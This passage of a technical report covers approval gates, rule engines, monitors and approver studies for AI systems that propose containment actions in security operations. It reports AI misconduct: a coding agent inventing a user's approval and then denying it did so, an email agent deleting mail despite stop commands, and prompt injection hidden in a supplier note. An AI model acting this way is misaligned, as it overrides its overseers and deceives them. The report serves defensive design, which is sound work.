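Addington also gives a proof that no disruptive action can reach a Tier 0 machine, even if an attacker has tampered with a log record. A fixed rule blocks every such action on a machine labelled Tier 0, whatever the AI proposes, and log text can't change the label. The proof holds only if the labels are right and the tools that carry out actions do exactly what the engine's design assumes. It covers only actions aimed at the machine itself, so the untested rule on sequences would have to catch an indirect action such as blocking a DNS server's address at the firewall.

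The rule's verdict is "block", not "escalate", so if an attacker takes over a domain controller and the AI correctly proposes isolating it, the engine returns an error and pages nobody. However, on the figures in the previous section, isolating a domain controller was the clearest case for asking a person. The same happens with unregistered machines, because Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the asset register as Tier 0. This default keeps the AI from isolating a new server that nobody has registered yet, but also a device that an intruder has just plugged into the network.

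Changing the verdict to "escalate" would fix both problems and preserve most of the proof, since no disruptive action on a Tier 0 machine could run without a person's decision. But the system would page approvers more often, sometimes about proposals that an attacker had provoked.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Putting the rules in an AI's prompt is a possible alternative to a rule engine, but in one test it had opposite effects on two capable models. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC, for which the models drafted response plans from a list of five actions. Isolating a computer and restoring one needed approval, and a plan broke the rules if it included either without a recorded approval. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered the share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke them from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude Sonnet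 4.6's share from 36% to 87%. A team that tested only one of the models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A rule-checking program then removed all 466 offending actions, 431 of them restorations and 35 isolations. None of the plans lost a step that the SOC's analysts had taken in the same incident. This offers limited reassurance, because the analysts' records contained no restorations, and the number of deleted isolations equals the number that only the models had proposed. In a semi-autonomous system, an action that lacks required approval should also go to the approval queue. The checker can defer such actions to a person, but the main results come from deleting them.

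### A closed list of actions

Even a permitted action can do damage if the AI writes the command that carries it out, since one stray character may change what the command does. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the AI doesn't write commands. It chooses from six actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user, and supplies only the target. Software then inserts the target into a command template written by engineers. The software rejects any action that is not on the list, any target in the wrong format and any finished command that contains forbidden programs or characters.

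In a live trial with three kinds of simulated attack, 54 alerts led to 41 proposals. Thirty-six correctly blocked the address of an attacker who was guessing passwords. One proposed stopping a program but took the target from the wrong part of the alert, and the format check would have rejected it. The last four came from an attack that misused a valid account. The AI proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling the account, and all four proposals passed every check. Koutidis and colleagues count the error as contained because blocking an address is on the permitted list. But a wrong block can stop a whole company's updates, and the attacker would have kept the account. The trial held all 41 proposals for manual approval, which was the only remaining safeguard against those four.

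The format check has a similar limitation. It would have caught the wrong program because the target didn't look like a program's identification number, but it would have passed a wrong number in the right format.

The same design puts a screen in front of the AI to stop hostile text. The screen raised the share of 200 adversarial inputs that the system recognised from 25.0% to 94.5%, and it wrongly stopped one of 1,000 harmless log lines. Most of the adversarial inputs came from general collections of harmful requests, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the screen handles text written to make a SOC isolate the wrong server. The screen also raised the median delay from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is about half of CrowdStrike's fastest breakout time. A smaller model in front of it cut the delay to 0.18 seconds but recognised only 58% of the adversarial inputs.

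### Abstaining when the AI disagrees with itself

None of these rules can tell whether a permitted action on a permitted target is a sensible one. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, look for a warning sign in the model's own answers. The model suggests three possible next actions and predicts, for each, how much longer the recovery would take. If the predictions disagree too much, the system withholds the plan and seeks feedback from an expert or from a simulated copy of the network, then asks the model again. It measures agreement as

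**λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)**

where *N* is the number of suggestions, *Tᵢ* is the prediction for each, T̄ is their average, and β, here 0.9, sets how severely the score treats disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1. The system abstains at 0.9 or below.

This threshold is hard to meet. The paper's example of similar predictions is 10, 12 and 11 more steps, which score 0.55, so the system would abstain. Even 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82, which is still too low. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be identical to pass.

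Hammar and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold using 100 sets of suggestions in which the selected action was known to be wrong, so that at most 5% of wrong selections should pass. This guarantee assumes that future mistakes resemble those 100. On 25 incidents from public datasets, 2% of actions were wrong with abstention and 6% without it. The complete system needed an average of 12 actions to recover from an incident, compared with 16 for the best rival model. It asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Comparing the number of actions leaves out the time an expert would spend answering these requests.

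The larger problem is that consistent answers can be wrong. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a model investigated each of 1,247 alerts three times and took a majority vote. This method dismissed 54% of the alerts that came from real attacks, compared with 40% for a single quick investigation. The formula also compares actions by their predicted recovery times and ignores what they would disrupt. Isolating a database server and blocking one outside address could score as perfectly consistent, even though isolating the server might close the business for a day.

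### Scoring the options by business impact

AgentSOC takes disruption into account. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, rate each possible action from two estimates, how well it would contain the attack and how much it would harm the business:

**score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact**

Their worked case involves a finance analyst's account that requests access to a database server it has never used before.

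| Option | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the analyst's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep watching | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

Unlike a single proposal, the ranking shows an approver the alternatives. But the weights limit how much business impact can change the ranking. If business impact runs from 0 to 1, isolating the workstation would still score 0.344 at maximum impact, three times as much as watching, so no amount of disruption could make the system recommend watching instead in this case.

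The formula also has no term for the chance of a false alarm. AgentSOC assigned a confidence of 0.21 to a harmless explanation, a misconfiguration. It then tested each explanation against a map of the network and discarded this one because it found no scheduled task or service linked to the account. That left only attacks as explanations when the system scored the options, although the test had ruled out just one innocent reason for the request. A manager could, for example, have given the analyst new duties that week.

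Roy and Singh present the method as a proof of concept. It covers one case on an invented network of 50 nodes, the impact figures are rough estimates, and no action actually ran. The half-second processing time shows that the method is fast enough but doesn't show whether its advice is good.

Sentinel-RL estimates impact more directly. Vallabhaneni and colleagues run each containment command in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to find out whether it would, for example, quarantine the only working DNS server. This could catch side effects that no rule covers, if the copy is up to date. Their experiments do not measure how often the twin's predictions are right.

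### Checking the evidence itself

Catching invented evidence requires comparing the proposal's claims with the logs. Tsegai and colleagues found that having the AI that wrote the proposal check it made matters worse. When a model reviewed its own decisions within the same conversation, it corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

In the revised system, one agent investigates an alert and commits to a conclusion. A program with no AI in it runs the searches and stores the results where the agents can't overwrite them. A second agent receives the conclusion and the stored results, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for claims that the results don't support. A third agent then decides whether to accept the conclusion. The system sorts alerts and does not propose containment, but wrongly calling an alert an attack is the error that leads to wrong containment.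 The third agent overturned 31 such errors and no correct conclusions, while about a dozen errors got through.

The separation may not account for all of the system's performance. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone did nearly as well as the full system, and chance could explain the difference. The full system used more than five times as much text per alert.

The new system did help with cases where the AI fails to write a proposal at all, which no check on proposals can catch. The simpler methods dismissed at least 40% of real attack alerts, often after a search returned nothing. The new system, which required stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, missed 3%.

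Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not look up account roles, machines' purposes or which maintenance work had been approved. Agent-Lock's registers hold those facts, but its sample code never opens the log. For the accountant's laptop, a program would need to confirm both that log entry 5592 records contact with a criminal server and that the laptop doesn't belong to a security tester whose job includes contacting such servers.

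## What states does a proposal pass through?

Once a proposal has passed the automatic checks, several people and programs can act on it, sometimes at the same time. An approver may accept it just as the AI system withdraws it, or the executor may crash halfway through the action. The approval system therefore treats each proposal as a state machine, with a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them. Any other move fails, such as one from "rejected" to "executing".

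Products name and divide the states differently, but a full list for containment would look like this:

| State | Who or what can move it on | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The rule check, to pending, approved or rejected | Action, target, evidence, model version |
| Pending | An approver, to approved or rejected; the clock, to expired; the AI system or an analyst, to withdrawn | Deadline, people notified, questions asked |
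| Approved | The executor, to executing, or to withdrawn if its own checks fail; an analyst, to withdrawn; the clock, to expired | Approver or rule, time, version approved |
| Rejected | Nobody | Approver or rule, time, reason |
| Expired | Nobody | Deadline, people who did not answer |
| Withdrawn | Nobody | Who withdrew it, and why |
| Executing | The executor, to succeeded, failed or outcome unknown | Start time, exact command |
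| Succeeded | A separate test, to confirmed or failed; an analyst, to rolled back | The tool's reply |
| Failed | Nobody; another attempt needs a new proposal | Error message |
| Outcome unknown | A separate test or an analyst, to confirmed or failed | Last command sent, time contact was lost |
| Confirmed | An analyst, to rolled back | The test and its result |
| Rolled back | Nobody | Who undid the action, and whether the undo worked |

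A proposal can be marked "approved" without a person reviewing it. When a low-risk action runs at once, the record can name the rule that allowed it. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard for requesting permissions, allows policy to approve a request automatically, in which case the reply arrives already marked "approved". The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, announced in June that one of its working groups had adopted the draft.

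In McGuinness's draft, a request starts as pending and moves once, to approved, denied, expired, cancelled or failed, and then can't change again. "Approved" is therefore an end state, whereas in the table an approved proposal goes on to run. The draft covers only the decision and leaves the action to another system. This separation helps preserve the record of who approved an action. If a team tracks the decision and the action together and stores only the current state, "failed" overwrites "approved" when an action fails, and the approver's name may be lost too. A team can also avoid this by adding a line to a history at every change of state. *AADP* (Saha, 2026), an individual's draft of a protocol for controlling what AI agents do, requires such a history and forbids anyone to edit or delete its lines.

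An approved action still has to pass a check before it runs. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that decides whether agents' actions may run, an approver's answer sends a waiting action back to "evaluating", not straight to "permitted". Saha requires the same check because someone may have engaged an emergency stop between the approval and the action.

*Faramesh* also treats any action without a valid decision record as denied. This is a sensible default for most software, but in a SOC it means the system can't contain anything if the decision database fails during an attack. An attacker could cause that failure on purpose. Staff therefore need a way to isolate a machine by hand that doesn't depend on the approval system, just as Cloudflare's engineers needed a repair tool that didn't depend on R2.

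The last few states in the table separate outcomes that many products merge. "Succeeded" means the tool accepted the command, and "confirmed" means a separate test found the intended effect. The identity-management company SailPoint makes this distinction for access requests, which can be "Completed Pending Verification" before they are "Completed". "Outcome unknown" applies when the connection is lost and the executor can't determine whether its command worked. The executor should not resend the command without checking first.

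Rolling back an action is also a containment decision, because reconnecting an infected laptop can restart the attack. Saha puts every reversal through the same checks as the original action. The "rolled back" state would then be the result of a second proposal, linked to the first.

### Where the state lives

An agent that keeps track of all this only in its own conversation may lose important details, such as the need to wait for an answer. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, many agents replace the older messages with a summary. This step is called compaction, and the summary may omit those details.

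An approval rule failed this way in February 2026 for Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval before acting. The rule had worked on a small test inbox. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent then tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop. Both the rule and the commands were only text for the model to read, and no control outside the model restricted its access to the mailbox.

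The state should therefore be kept in a durable store, such as a database that survives crashes and restarts. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to business software, saves the complete request before asking for approval, including the tool, its parameters, the target and the risk assessment. The agent can work on something else while the request is pending. After approval, the software runs the saved request, so the model can't change a detail by generating it again. After a rejection, the software returns the approver's reason to the agent.

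A database is also better suited to long waits than a running program. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that on Amazon's cloud platform for running agents, a wait that blocks routine health checks can end the session after 15 minutes. An approver may be away for longer than that. In McGuinness's draft, each request has an identifier that outlives the program that submitted it, so a new copy of the program can collect the answer days later.

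Durability doesn't help if the AI system can edit the store. The system needs permission to create a draft, attach evidence and withdraw its own proposals, but its account should not be able to mark a proposal "approved".

### Why the AI's word is not an approval

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found five typos. It then wrote itself a reply, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos. Dwyer (2026) reports in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that when he asked about this, the agent insisted he had sent the message.

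Dwyer had been running his agents with permission prompts switched off, so an approval gate might have stopped the publication. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), he objects to that diagnosis and argues that confusing the speakers is a separate fault from missing permission limits. He is right about the cause, but for a SOC, a gate that does not depend on the conversation protects against both faults because it works even when the model misidentifies the speaker.

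Asking a second AI to judge whether the user consented is less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that replaces the human approver. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from this model, partly because the agent might argue that the user had "implicitly approved" an action. Even so, the model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

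A coding assistant has to interpret such remarks because its users give instructions in conversation. A SOC can avoid this problem by counting an action as approved only when a signed-in approver has approved that particular proposal and the approval service has written the decision to the store. The executor reads only the store. If an attacker plants "the incident manager has approved this" in a log, the sentence may fool the AI system, but it can't change the proposal's state. The rule is occasionally annoying because an analyst who types "yes, go ahead" to the AI still has to open the proposal and approve it there.

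### Revoking a finance employee's sessions

Suppose an intruder signs in to the account of a clerk who pays a company's suppliers. Priya and Tom are both allowed to approve containment actions.

| Time | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:05 | The sign-in service logs a successful sign-in to the clerk's account from a country where she has never worked | – |
| 09:14:20 | The AI system writes proposal 4417, to revoke all of the clerk's sessions, and cites the log entry | Drafted |
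| 09:14:21 | The proposal passes the rule check; the system sets a deadline of 09:44 and pages Priya | Pending |
| 09:17:40 | Priya asks whether the clerk is travelling, and whether the address belongs to the company's VPN, which can make staff appear to be abroad | Pending |
| 09:19:10 | The AI system adds that the clerk has no trip booked, that the address is not the VPN's, and that the new session has set up a rule forwarding invoices to an outside mailbox | Pending |
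| 09:23:50 | Priya has joined a call about another incident, so Tom reads the new evidence and approves | Approved |
| 09:23:52 | The executor checks the approval and sends the command | Executing |
| 09:23:54 | The sign-in service accepts the command | Succeeded |
| 09:51:30 | The intruder's app tries to obtain a new access token, and the sign-in service refuses | Confirmed |

Priya's question leaves the proposal pending. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives this situation its own state, "hold", which means that necessary facts are missing. The same proposal may continue once someone supplies them. "Reject" means that reliable facts show a violation, and unrelated new evidence cannot reverse it. The design requires the software to distinguish the two states in its records.

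A SOC should do so as well, whether it adds a state or just logs the question. If Priya could only accept or reject, she might have rejected a correct proposal for lack of evidence, and the team would have counted it as one of the AI's mistakes in its statistics. But a genuine rejection has to be final, or the agent could resubmit the same claim until it reached a lenient approver. The agent may write a new proposal if it finds new evidence, but the approver should see the earlier rejection alongside it.

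Priya's question also delayed the approval. Tom approved six minutes after she asked, and meanwhile the intruder could read the clerk's mail. A mistaken revocation would have done little harm, so by the earlier comparison of harms, Priya should arguably have approved at once and asked afterwards. Her question did uncover the forwarding rule, which needs a second proposal because revoking the sessions does not remove it.

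### When two approvers answer at once

Suppose Priya still has the proposal open and clicks "reject" just as Tom clicks "approve". A carelessly written program would handle each click in two steps, first reading the state and then writing the new one. Both reads return "pending", so both writes go ahead. If Tom's write lands first, the executor may start revoking the sessions before Priya's write changes the state to "rejected". The database would then list the proposal as rejected even though the sessions had been revoked.

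The remedy is to combine the reading and the writing in a single database command. For Tom's click it might be:

```
UPDATE proposals
SET state = 'approved', decided_by = 'Tom', decided_at = now()
WHERE id = 4417 AND state = 'pending'
  AND version = 2 AND deadline > now();
```

The command changes the row for proposal 4417 only if the proposal is still pending. Priya's click sends a similar command with "rejected" in it. Since both commands change the same row, the database makes one wait for the other. Tom's command runs first, finds "pending" and changes one row. Priya's then finds "approved" and changes no rows. The program checks that count and shows Priya a message that Tom has already approved the proposal. This works only if both commands go to the same authoritative copy of the database, because two copies that synchronise later could each accept a different answer.

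The last line of the command prevents two other mistakes. The proposal's version number rose from 1 to 2 when the AI system added evidence, so an approver with an old page open can't approve without seeing the addition. The deadline check blocks a late approval even if the program that marks proposals as expired is running behind. Saha's protocol likewise requires a system to move a proposal from pending to approved in one indivisible step and to refuse a second or late approval. McGuinness treats withdrawal the same way, so an attempt to cancel a request that already has an answer produces a "conflict" error.

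Letting the first answer win is arbitrary, since Tom may have answered a tenth of a second sooner and been wrong. A team that fears mistaken containment more than delay could require two approvals for its most disruptive actions. In this example, Priya has two seconds to withdraw the proposal before the executor starts, which is too short to be useful. She would then have to request a rollback, but a session revocation can't be rolled back.

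The executor needs the same protection, because many systems run several copies of it in case one fails. Each copy tries to move the proposal from approved to executing, and only the one that succeeds sends the command. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an approval as a right to one execution, which a second worker or a retry cannot use again.

### How four products handle approval

Microsoft's *The Action center* documents the page where Defender users review proposed actions. The other three products are tools for building workflows, which are sequences of steps that software runs in order. Elastic's *waitForApproval* explains the ready-made approval step in Elastic's software, which many SOCs use to search logs. AWS describes how to build an approval step with its Step Functions service. Cloudflare's *Run Workflows* covers a function for developers, also named waitForApproval.

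| Product | While a proposal waits | What the product records | On rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It sits in a list of pending actions | Actions taken, and whether a person or automation started them | The action does not run |
| Elastic | The workflow pauses, "waiting for input" | The answer and, in newer versions, who gave it | The step succeeds with the answer "false", and the workflow continues |
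| AWS | The workflow pauses until someone returns its token | The history of the workflow; the customer's approval app must add the reviewer and the reason | The app can report a failure, which the workflow must handle |
| Cloudflare | The workflow's status is "waiting" | The workflow's status, plus any reason and approver's name that the developer passes on | The function raises an error |

Microsoft's page is the closest to a finished approval queue. Staff can approve or reject pending actions one at a time, or decide together on several of the same type, such as quarantining files. Grouping saves time when one piece of malware has reached fifty machines, but one careless click can then approve fifty actions. Each action should keep its own state, since one may fail while the rest succeed. McGuinness requires this for grouped requests and calls a mixed result "partial". A program may not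 treat a partial result as permission for any single item.

A second tab, History, is the log. Microsoft's list of its contents includes actions that staff approved and commands they ran by hand, but does not mention rejected actions. A team that wants to learn from its rejections should check where they end up. The nine kinds of action that Microsoft says staff can undo from this tab include isolating a device, containing a user and quarantining a file, but not revoking sessions.

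In Elastic, declining a proposal counts as a successful answer, so the workflow continues to its next step. The workflow's author has to add a condition so that the isolation step runs only if the approver said yes. If an engineer forgot the condition, the software would isolate the computer even though the approver had declined. Elastic warns about this and includes the condition in its example.

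Only the first response counts. Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* explains that the token that restarts the workflow works only once, so the software rejects any later response. The guide also warns against using Slack approval links for workflows that are destructive, affect production systems or are hard to reverse, because people can use the links without signing in to Elastic's software. However, the example for waitForApproval uses such links to request approval to isolate a computer.

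How long an Elastic workflow waits for approval depends on the version. Elastic's *waitForInput* documents an older, more flexible step that asks the approver to fill in a form. In version 9.4, this step waits indefinitely unless the whole workflow has a time limit. In version 9.5, it fails after 72 hours, though this change is still in preview. Version 9.5 also adds a simpler yes-or-no step, which fails after 24 hours. Both limits are far too long for an attack in progress, so a SOC has to set its own.

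Version 9.5 also adds the responder's name to the result that later steps can read. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a tutorial written for 9.4, says that the record should show who approved an action. But its sample workflow copies only the reviewer's notes into the case file, and its sample Slack message puts those notes after the words "Approved by", where the approver's name should be.

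With AWS, the customer builds more of the system. The workflow issues a token, a string that identifies the paused step, and sends it to the customer's approval app. The reviewer decides in the app, which returns the token with a report of success or failure. The app holds the credentials for restarting the workflow, so reviewers never handle them. AWS advises saving the evidence in durable storage before notifying anyone, so that the reviewer never opens a request whose evidence is missing. Only the app's log records the reviewer's name and reason, so an investigator has to match them with the workflow's history.

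Cloudflare handles rejection most safely. Its function raises an error, so later steps do not run unless the developer has written code to handle the error and continue. In Elastic's product, the action would go ahead if the developer forgot to handle the rejection.

A proposal may also go unanswered. In one example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an unanswered request produces an empty result, and the code checks for this and stops. The basic example on the same page, which processes an expense claim, has no such check. If an unanswered request does return an empty result, that code would wait seven days and then process a claim that nobody had approved.

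The general-purpose statuses in these tools also don't show what approvers decided. In Elastic's product, a workflow can still finish successfully after someone declines the action. In Cloudflare's, a rejection that the developer's code does not handle would presumably end as "errored", the same status as a crash. A SOC that builds on either product needs a separate field for the approval state to count rejections.

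## What should the approver see, and do approvers catch bad proposals?

A team can't tell from counts of approvals and rejections whether its approvers are attentive. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

The 93% approval rate is consistent with either careful or careless review, because most of the requests may have been sound. Suppose 95 of every 100 were. A careful user who approves 97% of the sound requests and 20% of the unsound ones approves 93% overall, as does a user who approves 93% of everything without reading it. The first user catches 80% of the unsound requests, while the second catches 7%. This catch rate is the *c* in the earlier cost comparison, and measuring it requires knowing which requests were unsound.

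People report that approving becomes a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since few people like to admit this. However, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This extra scrutiny may not help much in a SOC, where every proposal in the queue is serious, so none stands out.

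Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with anchoring and loss of skill. Anchoring makes people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Loss of skill comes from lack of practice. An analyst who has spent a year approving an AI's conclusions has had little practice at reaching conclusions alone, and needs that practice most when the AI is wrong.

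In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews. One manager said that when the tool works well, people could start skipping reviews because that is easier, until the model is making decisions and nobody has noticed the change.

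### Four versions of an approval screen

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps people catch bad proposals. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so an approver can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

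Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the volunteer to decide whether that broke the instruction.

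| Result | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate proposals approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57% | 68% | 77% | 82% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and it is uncertain whether arranging the facts helped further. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 proposals whether they saw the ledger or the log.

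Volunteers also refused more legitimate proposals with the better screens. They approved 110 of 120 with the plain prompt and 103 with the ledger. Chance could explain the difference, but if it is real, it would matter more in a SOC than in the experiment, where half of the proposals were bad. If only 5% were bad and people behaved as the volunteers did, they would decide correctly 89% of the time with the plain prompt and 85% with the ledger, because the extra refusals of legitimate proposals would outnumber the extra bad proposals caught. The ledger could still be worth having where a wrong action does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

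The earlier cost comparison assumed that approvers catch 80% of wrong proposals. These volunteers caught 76% with the best screen and 45% with the plain one. At 45%, the expected harm that approvers prevent in that example drops from $800 to $450 for the laptop and from $20,000 to $11,250 for the domain controller.

A SOC can't assume these percentages apply to its own analysts, because Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, not security staff, and the proposals concerned email, documents and purchasing. Experienced analysts might catch more bad proposals because they know what a domain controller does, or fewer because they see bad proposals so rarely that approving becomes automatic. The advantage of a full log over a plain prompt is more likely to hold in a SOC than the exact rates.

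### Can software work out the consequence?

The volunteers saw correct statements of the consequence. In real use, software would have to work out the consequence, and an approver can't react to a violation that the software has missed. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested their monitor separately. The monitor keeps its own record of the agent's actions, does not rely on the agent's account of them, and tracks which files came from which others.

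At 120 points where the next action would break the rules, the monitor detected 107 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" six times. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions by itself, including those for which it returned "unknown". With this blocking, one agent did something forbidden in six of 120 test runs, down from 52, and a second agent did so in seven, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks.

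These results depend on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps. Few SOCs have complete records of their network. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor should block clear violations and send unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing, which would leave approvers the cases where their judgement adds most.

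A wrong statement from the monitor could also mislead approvers. A tired approver might well believe a false claim that isolating a server would affect nobody. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people deliberately wrong summaries and measure how many they catch.

### When people choose "ask me first"

A team could try to spare its approvers some decisions by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

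Thirty-four people approved or denied every action. For another 44, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Overreaching actions | Approved every action | Model passed some on | Wrote rules first |
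|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to a person | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then they usually said yes. They had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. In 56 cases, a person had to decide on a kind of action that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

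The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the other two rates, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But this can't explain the whole difference. When actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically are included, overreaching actions ran 60% of the time in the rule-writing group and 40% of the time in the group that approved everything by hand.

Assignment was only partly random, because Yan first assigned people to all three groups at random and then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone. The gap was, if anything, slightly larger among the people from the randomised stage, although only 16 of them had written rules. The experiment does not show why the rule-writers approved more, but perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

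An action counts as "overreaching" here if nobody had asked for it, whether or not it was harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would be grateful for that. Without that call, the three approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains.

The participants were not security staff and had nothing at stake, whereas a SOC analyst applies an employer's policy and may be held responsible for the result. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in any policy that marks most actions as "needs approval", because it postpones the decision to a time when the approver may be busy. If a company already knows that it never wants the AI system to isolate the payroll server on payday, the policy should block that action rather than send it for approval.

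### What security analysts ask for

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 in their work between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about commands, mostly what an unfamiliar one did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to decide for themselves, and that tools should offer them evidence instead of recommendations.

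That conclusion goes a little further than the data. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential information, so asking it for a verdict would often have been pointless even if analysts wanted one. The model is also old, and analysts with a current agent that can search the logs might ask for verdicts more often. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a follow-up using two years of data.

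Other research in SOCs is consistent with this but doesn't measure whether analysts catch errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathered evidence and drafted reports in a working SOC while analysts kept the final decision. Only experienced analysts received it, and they could choose whether to use it. Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted to see a model's reasoning and sources so they could check them. But one interviewee had found that a model's citations are not always reliable, and another that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

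A controlled experiment supports those doubts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to sort simulated alerts into real threats, harmless oddities and false positives. An AI system made a recommendation for each alert and explained it in one of four ways, and every participant used all four.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
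|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasoning was the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The third kind of explanation, such as "this alert would have had a lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats", made people think harder, and they rated it the most tiring. The difference between the last two is small enough to be due to chance.

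This experiment is closer to SOC work than the others, but the sample was small, half of the participants were students, and Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Participants classified alerts rather than approving containment. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without AI help. It would not measure how often approvers catch bad containment proposals either.

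The question is pressing because most interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. In containment, this would send approvers more wrong proposals. If approvers miss a quarter of them, as the volunteers did with the best screen, more wrong actions will run.

### A screen for one containment action

Take the accountant's laptop again. An approval screen for isolating it might contain the following:

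| Part of the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Isolate laptop FIN-031, which belongs to an accountant |
| Effect of approving | She loses network access until someone reconnects the laptop. Two of her three colleagues are already cut off, and supplier payments are due at 17:00 |
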